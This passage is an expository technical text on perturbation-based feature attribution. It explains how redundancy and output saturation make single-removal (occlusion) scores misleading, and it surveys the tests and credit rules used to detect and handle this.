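The gradients are zero in every row, but the removal scores are all zero only in the last. The last three rows come from the same network, so redundancy depends on the input as well as the weights. A classifier might need the face in a photograph that shows only a dog's head, but not in a photograph of the whole dog. Good removal scores on one picture therefore don't guarantee good scores on another.

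Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of several recurrent networks by hand, so it was clear in advance which symbols should matter. One of these networks reads a string of round and square brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next. Its internal units are so saturated that three gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, gave every symbol a score of zero.

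Removing one symbol at a time still produced some nonzero scores on this network, but it marked the bracket that needed closing in only some strings and marked a different one in others. Setting a symbol to zero changes the input enough to leave a region where the output is flat, but the resulting score may still point to the wrong feature.

### When any few of many features suffice

Redundancy often involves more than two features. Suppose $m$ features are present, and the output is 1 if at least $k$ of them remain and 0 otherwise. Removing $r$ features leaves $m - r$, so the output falls only when

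$$r \geq m - k + 1$$

If an input has five features and any two are enough to keep the output at 1, one has to remove four to change the output. There are 5 ways to remove one feature, 10 ways to remove two and 10 ways to remove three, and the output stays at 1 in all 25 cases. There are 5 ways to remove four features, and each lowers the output to 0.

For example, a film review might contain five words of praise, any two of which are enough for a positive label. Deleting up to three of them would leave the label unchanged. A larger window, which deletes several neighbouring words at once, helps only if four of the words of praise are close enough together to fit inside it.

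For five features, the required number $k$ changes the scores abruptly:

| Features needed | Smallest removal that lowers the output | Score of each feature | Sum of scores | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

A single spare feature is enough to bring all five scores to zero. The scores are the same whether there is one spare feature or four, so they don't show how many features would have to be removed together to change the output.

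For any one of the five features, the other four have 16 subsets, including the empty one. If any two features suffice, adding the fifth changes the output for exactly 4 of those subsets, the ones with a single feature. Single removal, as Sarpong and Commey point out, tests only the subset that contains all four, where the fifth adds nothing.

### When every feature is necessary

The last row of the table shows the opposite error, overcounting, which also occurred with the product $x_1 x_2$ in the first section. The function $\min(i_1, i_2)$, which Shrikumar and colleagues also discuss, can be compared directly with the two-feature network. At (1, 1) its output is 1, and removing either feature lowers it to 0. Each feature scores 1, so the scores sum to 2, twice the total gap.

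| Input | $\min(1, i_1 + i_2)$ | $\min(i_1, i_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Both functions go from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the full input, but at different steps. When either feature suffices, the whole rise happens as the first feature arrives. When both are necessary, it happens as the second arrives. Single removal compares only the last two rows of the table, so it gives each feature nothing in one case and the entire rise in the other. (The single-addition score compares the first two rows and makes the reverse error.)

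Overcounting is usually less harmful than a score of zero. If someone wants to know which features the network relied on, scores of 1 and 1 identify both correctly. The scores mislead only someone who reads them as shares of the output, because two features cannot each have produced all of it.

The output can saturate even when the features are not equally large. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), where the output is 1. The gradient for $x_2$ is 0 because lowering $x_2$ from 3 to 1 does not change the output. Removing either feature lowers the output to 0, so both features score 1 when scored by removal.

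One input can contain both necessary and redundant features. Shrikumar and colleagues simulated 200-base DNA sequences and inserted up to three copies each of the motifs that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 recognise. One of their network's tasks was to detect whether both motifs were present.

If a sequence contained two copies of the GATA1 motif and one copy of the TAL1 motif, removing the TAL1 motif would lower a perfect detector's output from 1 to 0, while removing either GATA1 copy alone would change nothing. The TAL1 motif would score 1 and each GATA1 copy would score 0. These scores would sum to exactly the total gap, even though the output depends on the presence of a GATA1 motif as much as on the presence of a TAL1 motif.

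### Plateaus made by the output layer

In the networks above, the plateau is part of how they combine their features. A classifier can also create one in its last step, when it turns a logit $z$ into a probability. With two possible answers, this step is usually the sigmoid function:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The curve is steep around $z = 0$ and almost flat when the probability is near 0 or 1. Suppose two features each add 6 to the logit, so the full input has a logit of 12 and the baseline has a logit of 0. The choice of output then decides what single removal finds:

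| Output | Full input | One feature removed | Score of each feature | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.999994 | 0.997527 | 0.0025 | 0.5 |
| Log-probability | −0.000006 | −0.002476 | 0.0025 | 0.693 |
| Logit | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The two scores together account for about one percent of the total gap on the probability scale but all of it on the logit scale, because the model is linear up to the logit. Taking the logarithm of the probability does not help, because it spreads out only probabilities close to 0.

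A feature's probability score also depends heavily on the other evidence. If only one of the two features is present, removing it lowers the logit from 6 to 0 and the probability from 0.9975 to 0.5. Its score is about 0.4975, roughly 200 times larger than when the second feature is also present, although the removed feature adds 6 to the logit in both cases. This makes probability scores hard to compare between inputs that the network classifies with different confidence.

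For a single input, the sigmoid changes the ratios between feature scores but preserves their ranking, because it is an increasing function. If the contributions are 9 and 3 instead of 6 and 6, the probability scores are about 0.047 and 0.00012, a ratio of about 400, while the logit scores differ by a factor of 3. Rounding can destroy this ranking. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid returns exactly 1 once the logit passes about 17, so every feature whose removal leaves the logit above that point gets a score of exactly zero.

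Shrikumar and colleagues argue for logits with an example from their own method, DeepLIFT, whose scores always sum to the total gap. The output is $\sigma(x_1 + x_2)$ and both features have a baseline of 0, so the total gap can never exceed 0.5. For the input (50, 0), the features score 0.5 and 0. For (100, 100), each scores 0.25. The first feature has doubled its contribution to the logit and lost half its score. (The text gives the output in the second case as very close to 0, but the sigmoid of 200 is very close to 1.)

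Single removal does worse on this example. It gives the same scores of 0.5 and 0 for (50, 0), but for (100, 100) it scores both features at practically zero, because either feature alone keeps the probability near its maximum.

### Which output to explain

With more than two classes, the last step is usually the softmax function. It raises $e$ to the power of each class's logit and divides by the total, so the probabilities sum to 1. For a class $c$ with logit $z_c$ and probability $p_c$, the main candidates for the output are:

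| Output | Formula | What the single-removal score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | $p_c$ | The change in the network's stated confidence |
| Logit | $z_c$ | The change in the class's own score, before any comparison with other classes |
| Log-odds | $\log \frac{p_c}{1 - p_c}$ | The change in the odds of $c$ against all the other classes together |
| Class margin | $z_c - z_d$ | The change in the lead of $c$ over one chosen rival $d$ |

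Probability is the right output to score when someone acts on the probability itself. If a clinic refers every patient whose predicted risk exceeds 0.9, a patient whose risk falls from 0.999994 to 0.9975 is referred either way, so a score near zero is useful. The logit score of 6 would mislead here, because a fall in the logit from 40 to 34 would give the same score even though it changes the probability too little to affect any decision.

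The logit better measures how much evidence a feature supplied, but with several classes it can give a high score to a feature that doesn't affect the prediction. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If the classes are "cat", "dog" and "car", a patch that raises each logit by 5 would still score 5 for "cat".

Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a feature's mean contribution over all $n$ classes. They apply the correction to DeepLIFT's contributions, but the same arithmetic works for single-removal scores computed on logits:

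$$R'_{i,c} = R_{i,c} - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} R_{i,j}$$

If removing a patch lowers the three logits by 5, 5 and 2, the mean drop is 4, and subtracting it gives corrected scores of 1, 1 and −2. The patch is therefore evidence for an animal and against a car. The correction needs no extra forward passes, because each pass already returns the logits for every class.

The patch's score for the class margin shows whether the patch helps to tell a cat from a dog, which the corrected score for "cat" still does not show. The patch scores 5 − 5 = 0 for the margin of "cat" over "dog" and 5 − 2 = 3 for the margin of "cat" over "car".

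Shrikumar and colleagues used the margin in this way to test attribution methods on handwritten digits. To turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6, they scored each pixel by its contribution to the original digit minus its contribution to the target digit. They then erased up to 157 of the highest-scoring pixels, a fifth of the image, and measured how much the log-odds between the two digits changed.

The margin should be computed against the same rival class for every removal. If the rival is instead whichever other class has the highest logit after each removal, a score can change simply because the rival has changed.

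In a two-class model with a sigmoid output, the log-odds equal the logit. With more classes, the log-odds compare the chosen class with all the others combined. Prediction difference analysis, described in the previous section, uses log-odds in base 2, so a fall of 6 in the logit of a two-class model would give a weight of evidence of about 8.7. The method therefore avoids the plateau of the output layer, apart from the effect of its small adjustment to the probabilities.

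Some remote interfaces return only probabilities. The margin is still available as $\log(p_c / p_d)$, and the log-odds can be computed from $p_c$, but both need enough decimal places. An interface that rounds to four decimals returns 1.0000 instead of 0.999994, which makes the log-odds infinite.

### Plateaus inside the network

Measuring the logit instead of the probability avoids a zero score only if the saturation comes from converting logits to probabilities. Suppose the logit is $12 \cdot \min(1, i_1 + i_2)$ and both inputs are 1. The logit is 12, and it stays at 12 when either input is set to 0. The probability, log-odds and margin also stay the same, because the network computes them from the logits. In general, if removing an input has no effect beyond some layer, it cannot change any output computed after that layer.

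Another of Hao's networks shows this with logits as the output. It detects whether a string of the letters a, b, c and d contains any of four ordered pairs, one of which is an a somewhere before a b. In "acb", removing either the a or the b destroys the pair, so both letters get positive scores. In "aacb", the b keeps its score, but each a scores 0 because the other a still completes the pair.

The logit depends on one of the network's counters, which tracks how many b's have an earlier letter that completes a pair. The string "aacb" has one such b, and it still has one when an a is missing, so the logit doesn't change and the score is zero.

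Hao built a second network for the same task that agrees with the first on every string. This network tracks its progress through the string as a state. Replacing a letter with zeros resets that state to the beginning, which has the same effect as deleting everything up to and including that letter. On "aacb", the first a scores 0, but the second a and the irrelevant c get nonzero scores. These extra scores come from the reset, so a nonzero score does not show that the network has no redundancy.

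Inner layers can also shrink scores without bringing them to zero. A third network from Hao keeps a count, adding a fixed step for each a and subtracting the same step for each b. It then passes the count through tanh, which flattens on both sides, to produce the logit. The string "aaabb" has one more a than b.

With Hao's weights, removing an a lowers this logit from about 0.43 to 0, a larger change than removing a b, which raises it to 0.73. Both removals shift the count by the same amount, but the curve is flatter in the direction that removing a b shifts it. Hao reports the same pattern, with the rarer letter getting the weaker score when the numbers of the two letters differ.

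Some layers produce redundancy without a fixed ceiling, such as the max pooling layers in many image networks, which pass on only the largest of several neighbouring values. If two features produce values of 5 and 4, the layer returns 5. Removing the stronger feature lowers the output by 1, to 4, and removing the weaker one changes nothing. The two scores sum to 1, although removing both features together would lower the output by 5, to the baseline of zero.

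The logits of trained image classifiers can also flatten. Walker and colleagues gradually brightened images from black and recorded the logit of the predicted class. In one example, the logit rose from 0 to 7.2 within the first fifth of the path. They call the flat stretches of such a path "saturation." Because they changed all the pixels together, their result shows that a logit can plateau, but not that the pixels can substitute for one another.

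How often saturation matters depends on the network and the data. In the experiment on handwritten digits, integrated gradients performed about as well as multiplying each pixel by its gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues took this as a sign that saturation is uncommon on those images, since saturation should have made the simpler method perform worse. But the experiment compared gradient methods, which do not fail in the same cases as removing inputs, and small images of digits are much simpler than photographs.

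Storing the logits along with the probabilities requires no extra forward passes. If the probability scores are close to zero and the logit scores are not, saturation at the output layer is masking the effect. If both are zero, the features may be redundant inside the network or may not matter at all, and choosing a different output cannot distinguish these cases.

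## Testing whether single removals have missed something

Distinguishing a redundant feature from an irrelevant one requires running the network with more than one feature missing. The computation needed ranges from a single extra forward pass to many rounds of retraining, depending on the method.

### Comparing the sum with the total gap

The cheapest test runs the network on the whole baseline input $b$. This gives the total gap, from which one subtracts the sum of the single-removal scores:

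$$\Delta = \big(f(x) - f(b)\big) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

If the features do not interact, $\Delta$ is zero. When the total gap is positive, a positive $\Delta$ means that the scores add up to less than the gap, which suggests redundancy. A negative $\Delta$ means that they add up to more, which suggests that the features depend on each other for their effect. At the input (1, 1), $\Delta$ is 1 for $\min(1, i_1 + i_2)$ and −1 for $\min(i_1, i_2)$. If the features suppress the output and the total gap is negative, the meanings of the two signs are swapped.

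The comparison works only if the features cover the input exactly once, because overlapping windows count the same evidence several times. It should also use logits where possible, since a sigmoid can cause a large shortfall by itself. A blank image is much further from the training data than an image with one patch missing, so part of the gap may be the network's response to the blank image itself.

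Even when the measurement is clean, a shortfall and an excess can cancel. Take four features, all equal to 1, and a baseline of zero:

$$f(a, b, c, d) = \min(1, a + b) + \min(c, d)$$

The output is 2 and the baseline output is 0. Removing $a$ or $b$ changes nothing, because either one keeps the first term at 1. Removing $c$ or $d$ lowers the second term to 0. The scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which sum to the total gap of 2 even though $a$ and $b$ produce half the output and score 0. A nonzero $\Delta$ is good evidence of interaction, but a zero $\Delta$ does not rule it out, because shortfalls and excesses can cancel.

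### Removing groups

Removing all the members of a suspected group at once avoids this cancellation. In the example, removing both $a$ and $b$ lowers the output from 2 to 1, although their scores sum to 0.

If no particular group is suspected, a good first test is to remove every feature that scored close to zero, all at once. This takes one forward pass and works however many redundant copies of the evidence there are, because it removes them all. If removing the whole group lowers the output but removing either half does not, each half contains enough evidence to maintain the output without the other.

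In a photograph, the low-scoring patches can cover most of the image, so blanking them all may lower the output even if none of them matters. Testing smaller groups with two different fillers is more reliable.

Testing pairs shows which features interact. For features $i$ and $j$, the interaction is the fall in the output when both are missing, minus their separate scores:

$$I_{ij} = \big(f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = b_i,\, x_j = b_j]})\big) - R_i - R_j$$

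In the example, $I_{ab}$ is 1, $I_{cd}$ is −1 and the other four pairs give 0. But 196 patches form 19,110 pairs, and removing features in pairs cannot reveal a case where any one of three features is enough to maintain the output. It is usually better to use knowledge of the input to choose which features to remove together, such as both eyes of an animal, repeated words of praise or all copies of a motif.

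Removing the low-scoring features together can still miss a feature whose substitute has a high score. For the network $\min(1, i_1 + i_2)$ with inputs 1 and 0.4, single removals give scores of 0.6 and 0. Only the second feature has a low score, so the test removes it alone and the output stays at 1, although that feature by itself would raise the output from 0 to 0.4.

### Adding features to an empty input

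The single-addition score measures this effect, by putting one feature at a time into the baseline. It needs $N$ more forward passes. The two kinds of score are exact opposites in the four-feature example:

| Feature | Single-removal score | Single-addition score |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 1 |
| $b$ | 0 | 1 |
| $c$ | 1 | 0 |
| $d$ | 1 | 0 |

A feature that does not interact with the others gets the same score whether it is added alone or removed from the full input. If a feature's addition score is higher, the other features partly make up for its absence, and if its removal score is higher, it needs the others to have its full effect. A feature can matter even if both scores are zero. For example, when any two of five features are enough to raise the output, adding one alone has no effect, and neither does removing one from the full set, so all five get zero on both tests.

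Addition scores are less reliable on photographs, because a single patch on a grey canvas looks nothing like the training data.

Biological sequences offer a better background. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, plant a pattern $\phi$ in many background sequences and average the change in the output:

$$\hat{I}(\phi) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{n=1}^{M} \big( f(x_n^{\phi}) - f(x_n) \big)$$

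Here $x_n$ is one of $M$ background sequences, and $x_n^{\phi}$ is the same sequence with part of it replaced by the pattern. Averaging over the backgrounds keeps motifs that occur by chance in a single background from determining the result.

They applied this to ResidualBind, a convolutional network that predicts how strongly a protein binds to a short stretch of RNA. One version of the network predicted binding for RBFOX1, a protein whose known motif is UGCAUG. In-silico mutagenesis gave different results for two sequences with high predicted binding. One sequence contained a perfect copy of the motif. The other instead contained several weaker sites, each with at least two mismatches.

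This suggested that the effects of weak sites add up, which mutating one letter at a time could not establish. Koo and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 random 41-letter sequences and placed one, two and three copies of UGCAUG in each. They did the same with AGAAUG, a weaker site with two mismatches. For both patterns, the predicted binding rose roughly linearly with the number of copies.

A straight line is evidence against saturation over that range, because if one copy were enough to bring the output to a plateau, the second and third would have added nothing. Planting increasing numbers of copies therefore directly tests for redundancy between them, and the point where the line bends shows how many copies are enough. The result applies to the network's predicted log-transformed binding score, and the line could bend on another output scale.

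The copies did interact when they were very close together, which reduced their combined effect. This agrees with the physics, since two protein molecules cannot occupy the same space. Koo and colleagues also planted every possible six-letter pattern, and UGCAUG had the largest effect. When they changed single letters of the motif, the changes in its effect correlated with laboratory measurements of binding strength ($p = 0.0015$), an outside check that few tests of attributions include.

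The choice of background could have influenced these results, so the researchers repeated the copy-number experiment with seven kinds of background, including shuffled sequences and real sequences with weak or strong binding, and the conclusion held. They advise repeating this check for other datasets, because their own was designed to be unusually diverse.

An average over backgrounds can still hide the effect of context. For another protein, VTS1, the same motif raised predicted binding more in the loop of a folded RNA hairpin than in its stem. The method also requires a candidate pattern to plant. Because it measures an average effect, it does not show whether a particular copy in a given sequence is redundant. To test that, Koo and colleagues suggest keeping the rest of the sequence fixed, replacing the suspected feature with random letters and averaging over many replacements.

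### Correlating scores with the effect of random groups

When there is no candidate pattern or group, one can test random groups instead. Ancona and colleagues define a property called Sensitivity-n for this purpose. An attribution satisfies it if, for every group of $n$ features, the group's scores sum to the change in the output when all $n$ are removed:

$$\sum_{i \in S} R_i = f(x) - f(x_{[x_S = 0]}) \quad \text{for every } S \text{ with } |S| = n$$

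Single-removal scores satisfy it for $n = 1$ by construction. Completeness is the case where $n$ equals the total number of features.

No method satisfies the property for every $n$ on a nonlinear network, so the researchers measured how nearly it holds. For each input and each $n$, they drew 100 random groups and computed the correlation between the summed scores and the change in the output. The four-feature example shows how this detects what the sum test missed:

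| Features removed | Summed scores | Falls in the output | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1 for all six pairs | Undefined |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | Undefined |

With three features removed, the correlation is perfectly negative. The groups with the lowest summed scores contain both $a$ and $b$, so removing those groups has the largest effect. With all four removed, there is only one group, and its summed score exactly matches the effect of removing it.

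Ancona and colleagues ran the test on networks for handwritten digits, small colour images, photographs and film reviews, averaging over a thousand inputs per dataset. In every experiment, the correlation for single removal fell steadily as $n$ grew, though on simple networks it stayed fairly high for medium-sized groups. They concluded that single removal is best at identifying the few most important features, and recommended integrated gradients or DeepLIFT for effects that involve many features together.

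The exception was a very shallow network for film reviews. All the methods agreed on this network, and the correlation stayed near its maximum for almost every $n$, because the network treated each word nearly independently. A flat, high curve is therefore good evidence that single removals are enough for a given network and type of input.

Removing random groups of patches is a weak test for small amounts of redundancy. If two of 196 patches can replace each other, a random group of 20 contains both only about 1 percent of the time. Groups of 98 contain both about 25 percent of the time, but each removes half the picture.

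When saturation is complete, every score is zero, so all the sums are equal and the correlation is undefined. Software may drop such inputs from the average, which would hide the worst failures, so they are worth counting separately.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion curves test the order of the scores, not their size. For a deletion curve, one replaces the highest-ranked feature with its baseline, then the next highest, and so on, recording the output at each step. A good ranking makes the output fall early, so the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the highest-ranked features first, so a good ranking gives a large area. Each curve needs up to $N$ forward passes per input, though most users reduce this by changing many pixels per step.

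Redundancy affects the two curves differently. Suppose an input has 100 features, either of two is enough to keep the output at 1, and the other 98 do nothing:

| Ranking | Step at which insertion raises the output | Step at which deletion lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Both redundant features first | 1 | 2 |
| One first, the other in a random place | 1 | 51 on average |
| All features in random order | 34 on average | 67 on average |

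A ranking that has only one of the two features at the top gets a perfect insertion score but a very poor deletion score, because the output stays high until the other feature is also removed. Single removal gives all 100 features a score of zero, so its ranking is arbitrary. One should break such ties at random, because sorting software often keeps tied pixels in their original order, which makes the curve depend on where the object is in the image.

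*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) similarly points out that a large area under the insertion curve shows that the restored pixels are sufficient to produce the output along one particular sequence of altered images. Neither the insertion curve nor the deletion curve constrains the computation inside the network, so a network can return to its original output through a different internal computation.

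Sometimes no single ranking of features gives the best set at every size. Consider $f = \max(0.6a,\ \min(b, c))$ with all three features equal to 1. The best single feature to keep is $a$, which gives 0.6, but the best two are $b$ and $c$, which give 1. A ranking cannot put $a$ first and also have $b$ and $c$ as its top two. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, call the missing property monotonicity, which requires the best set of $n$ features to lie inside the best set of $n + 1$. They consider it unrealistic for many real models, yet anyone who explains an output with a single heat map implicitly assumes it.

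These curves also favour methods that resemble the test. If a deletion curve uses the same features and baseline as the single-removal scores, ranking by those scores guarantees the largest possible first drop, because the first feature removed is the one with the largest score. The guarantee covers only that step, because the scores don't measure what happens once other features are missing.

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (August 2026) compares plain occlusion with masks from a new method, and its results fit this pattern. Occlusion's insertion and deletion curves were steeper at first, but the new masks had the better area under the curve on both. Redundancy would cause this fall-off after a strong start, though the experiment did not test for it.

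In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that which attribution method scores best can depend on the test's baseline, even for a linear model. If the test sets features to zero, occlusion, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input are all optimal. RISE, which scores pixels by the model's outputs on many randomly masked copies of an image, is also optimal. If the test adds uniform noise instead, plain gradients and their smoothed version are optimal.

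In a linear model, setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, which is also the feature's single-removal score. Adding noise to the feature changes the output by the weight times the noise, so on average only the weight matters.

Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 photographs. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed considerably with the baseline. Their ranking by insertion score was much more stable, but 80 percent of that score came from images far outside the training distribution. They suspect that the insertion score mainly reflects how quickly a method moves the image out of that region, so the stability of the ranking is not a reason to trust it.

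Møller and colleagues trained a second network, Ra-NEM, to produce rankings that directly optimise the insertion and deletion curves, which makes the method as close as possible to the test. They scored each method by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, and averaged the result over four image classifiers, using 1,000 photographs. Ra-NEM scored 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE (random masks), 0.374 for integrated gradients and 0.294 for plain gradients. They did not include plain occlusion in the comparison.

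Ra-NEM's training used random noise and the same blurring and zeroing as the evaluation, so a high score was to be expected. But on the older network VGG16 it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE, which uses random masks.

The researchers also changed the replacement on one network, ConvNeXt. The scores changed a lot, but Ra-NEM still ranked first, RISE (random masks) second and integrated gradients third. This does not contradict Picard and colleagues, because three methods with large gaps between their scores are less likely to change rank than 15 methods with small gaps.

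It is best to plot the whole curve, include a random ranking as a control, and repeat the test with a baseline that was not used to compute the scores. A steep start followed by a long plateau suggests that the ranking places some necessary features near the top but not the interchangeable ones.

### Building an input with known redundancy

All of these tests share a difficulty: on an ordinary photograph, nobody knows which features are redundant. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, avoided it by making the redundant features themselves. They started with an image of random noise and optimised two patches on it, leaving the weights of the trained classifier unchanged. For the first patch, $p_1$, they minimised

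$$L(p_1) + \big(f(\{p_1, p_2\}) - f(\{p_2\})\big)^2$$

Here $f(\{p_1, p_2\})$ is the output for one class when both patches are on the noise background. The term $L(p_1)$ pushes that output towards a fixed value, and the squared term keeps the output about the same when $p_1$ is removed and $p_2$ remains. They optimised $p_2$ in the same way at the same time. Either patch alone then gives about the same output as both together, which reproduces the two-feature network of the previous section inside a real image classifier.

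Because the patches contribute equally, the researchers wanted an attribution method to credit both. They added up the attributions inside each patch and computed the correlation between the two totals across the generated images. The correlation is positive if a method credits both patches more on some images and less on others, and negative if it credits one patch at the expense of the other.

The researchers tested nine methods. Extremal perturbation searches for a small region that preserves the output, and the information bottleneck adds noise to hidden features while keeping the information needed for the prediction. The other seven use gradients or the activity of inner layers. The last column comes from a separate test with a null patch, which the researchers optimised to have no effect on the output being explained. This column gives the attribution inside the null patch relative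 to the total, so lower is better.

| Method | Correlation between redundant patches | Attribution to a null patch |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation | −0.680 | 0.047 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.571 | 0.452 |
| Information bottleneck | −0.223 | 0.211 |
| FullGrad | −0.130 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.212 | 0.534 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.221 | 1.03 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.243 | 0.135 |
| Gradient | 0.310 | 0.835 |
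| Guided backpropagation | 0.703 | 0.704 |

Extremal perturbation got the lowest correlation because one patch is enough to preserve the output, so the smallest sufficient region usually contains only one. The information bottleneck has a similar goal and also tends towards a single patch. Both methods identify evidence that the network can use, but their maps don't show that a second, equally good piece of evidence exists.

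Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back through the network, has the best correlation (0.703), but it also gives a large share of its attribution to the null patch, which does nothing. Khakzar and colleagues warn that it may credit both redundant patches only because it credits every visible pattern. Its correlation is therefore not evidence that it handles saturation well. Of the nine methods, only Grad-CAM combines a positive correlation with a low score on the null patch, and its correlation is modest.

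The correlation does not measure how evenly a method splits credit between the two patches. It would be 1 for a method that always gave the first patch nine times as much credit as the second, and close to 0 for one that split the credit evenly on average but with independent noise in each patch. The value of 0.212 for integrated gradients therefore does not show that the method favours one patch. Finding out would require the individual totals.

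The researchers did not test plain occlusion. The images are designed so that it would score both patches close to zero, and a correlation between two sets of near-zero numbers would mostly reflect optimisation error. A better way to test single removal with these images is to compare each patch's score with the fall in the output when both patches are covered.

Building the images requires the network's gradients and careful balancing of the loss terms, which the researchers found difficult. The same images can then be used to test any number of methods. But each contains only two patches on noise, so they show how a method treats known redundancy, not how much redundancy ordinary photographs contain.

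### Removing features and retraining

The most expensive test deals with the fact that altered inputs look unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call it remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of each image, such as 10 or 50 percent, with the mean colour.
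3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images. Hooker and colleagues trained five for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

Hooker and colleagues retrain the network after replacing pixels because altered images can lower accuracy just by looking unfamiliar. In their control, replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53 percent. Most of the drop therefore came from the images' unfamiliar appearance rather than from lost information. Deletion curves carry the same risk because they do not involve retraining.

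The retrained accuracy also shows that photographs contain a lot of redundant information. This differs from redundancy in the original network, because a retrained network can do without features that the original relied on, as with the word vectors of Li and colleagues.

A fall in accuracy is therefore easier to interpret than no fall. If removing features by rank lowers accuracy more than removing them at random, the removed features were very likely informative. Otherwise, they may have been uninformative, or other features may contain the same information. Hooker and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which four of 16 features carry the same signal, so accuracy may not fall until all four are removed.

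*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) uses the example review "The movie is great. I really liked it." An attribution method may correctly report that a network relies on "great". If someone masks that word and retrains, the new network can learn from "liked" instead, so accuracy stays high and the correct attribution looks wrong.

Recursive ROAR addresses this by recomputing the attributions after each round of masking and retraining. Once "great" is masked, a good method should rank "liked" highly, so the next round masks it too. On the artificial data with four redundant features, Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as the correct removal order, while ordinary ROAR did worse. On a dataset of long medical records about diabetes, only the recursive version showed that gradients were better than random.

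Single removal would get only part of this benefit. If the network can use either of two words, both score zero in the first round, and the method does not prioritize masking either. Once one of them is masked by chance, the other can get a positive score in the next round. Removing several tokens per round may also leave redundant words in place, even when the ranking is good. Madsen and colleagues masked tokens in steps of 10 percent because retraining after every token takes too much computation. A check with single-token steps changed the numbers but not their conclusions.

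Redundancy between neighbouring pixels may also bias ROAR towards smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that, on the small colour images of CIFAR10, accuracy did not fall until 70 percent of the pixels had been removed using integrated gradients, DeepSHAP or guided backpropagation. Methods with smooth maps scored much better, and smoothing the maps of one slightly weaker method brought it level with the best. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a related benchmark, ROAD.

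A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels have similar colours. If a map selects scattered pixels, the retrained network can infer them from their neighbours, but it can do so less easily if a smooth map selects whole regions. Occlusion with large patches produces smooth maps, so ROAR could give it too good a score regardless of whether its attributions are right. A fair comparison would smooth the competing maps to the same degree before ranking their pixels.

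## Deciding how much credit a redundant feature should get

Tests for redundancy can show that two features are interchangeable, but not what score each should get. The user first has to decide what the score is for. Zero is correct for each feature if the user wants to know whether the output would change without it, but wrong if the user wants to know whether the feature could produce the output by itself, or how much of the output to credit to it. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two disagreeing attribution methods is correct, because choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep.

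### Four credit rules

The first two rules are necessity, which is the single-removal score, and sufficiency, which is the single-addition score. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, call these two notions the building blocks of all successful explanations. The third rule, the Shapley value, divides the total gap among the features and gives interchangeable features equal shares.

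The fourth rule is the degree of responsibility, which Chockler and Halpern (2004) define in *Responsibility and Blame*. Let $c$ be the smallest number of other features one has to remove before removing this one changes the outcome. The feature's degree of responsibility is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + c}$$

If no set of other removals makes the feature decisive, its degree is 0. The rule needs a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the predicted class stays the same.

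The four rules give different scores even in very small cases. In each column below, the total gap is 1 and every feature gets the same score:

| Rule | Either of two suffices | Any two of five suffice | Both of two are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity (single removal) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sufficiency (single addition) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal share (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

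When any two of five features suffice, a feature is decisive only if exactly one other feature remains. Three others must be removed first, so its degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 3) = 1/4.

### The Shapley value and its axioms

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. For attribution, the players are the features. One starts from the baseline, adds the features one at a time in some order, and credits each with the change in the output when it arrives. The Shapley value is the average of this credit over all orders. With $D$ for the set of all $N$ features and $F(x_S)$ for the output when only the features in $S$ are present, the formula is:

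$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N - |S| - 1)!}{N!} \big[F(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - F(x_S)\big]$$

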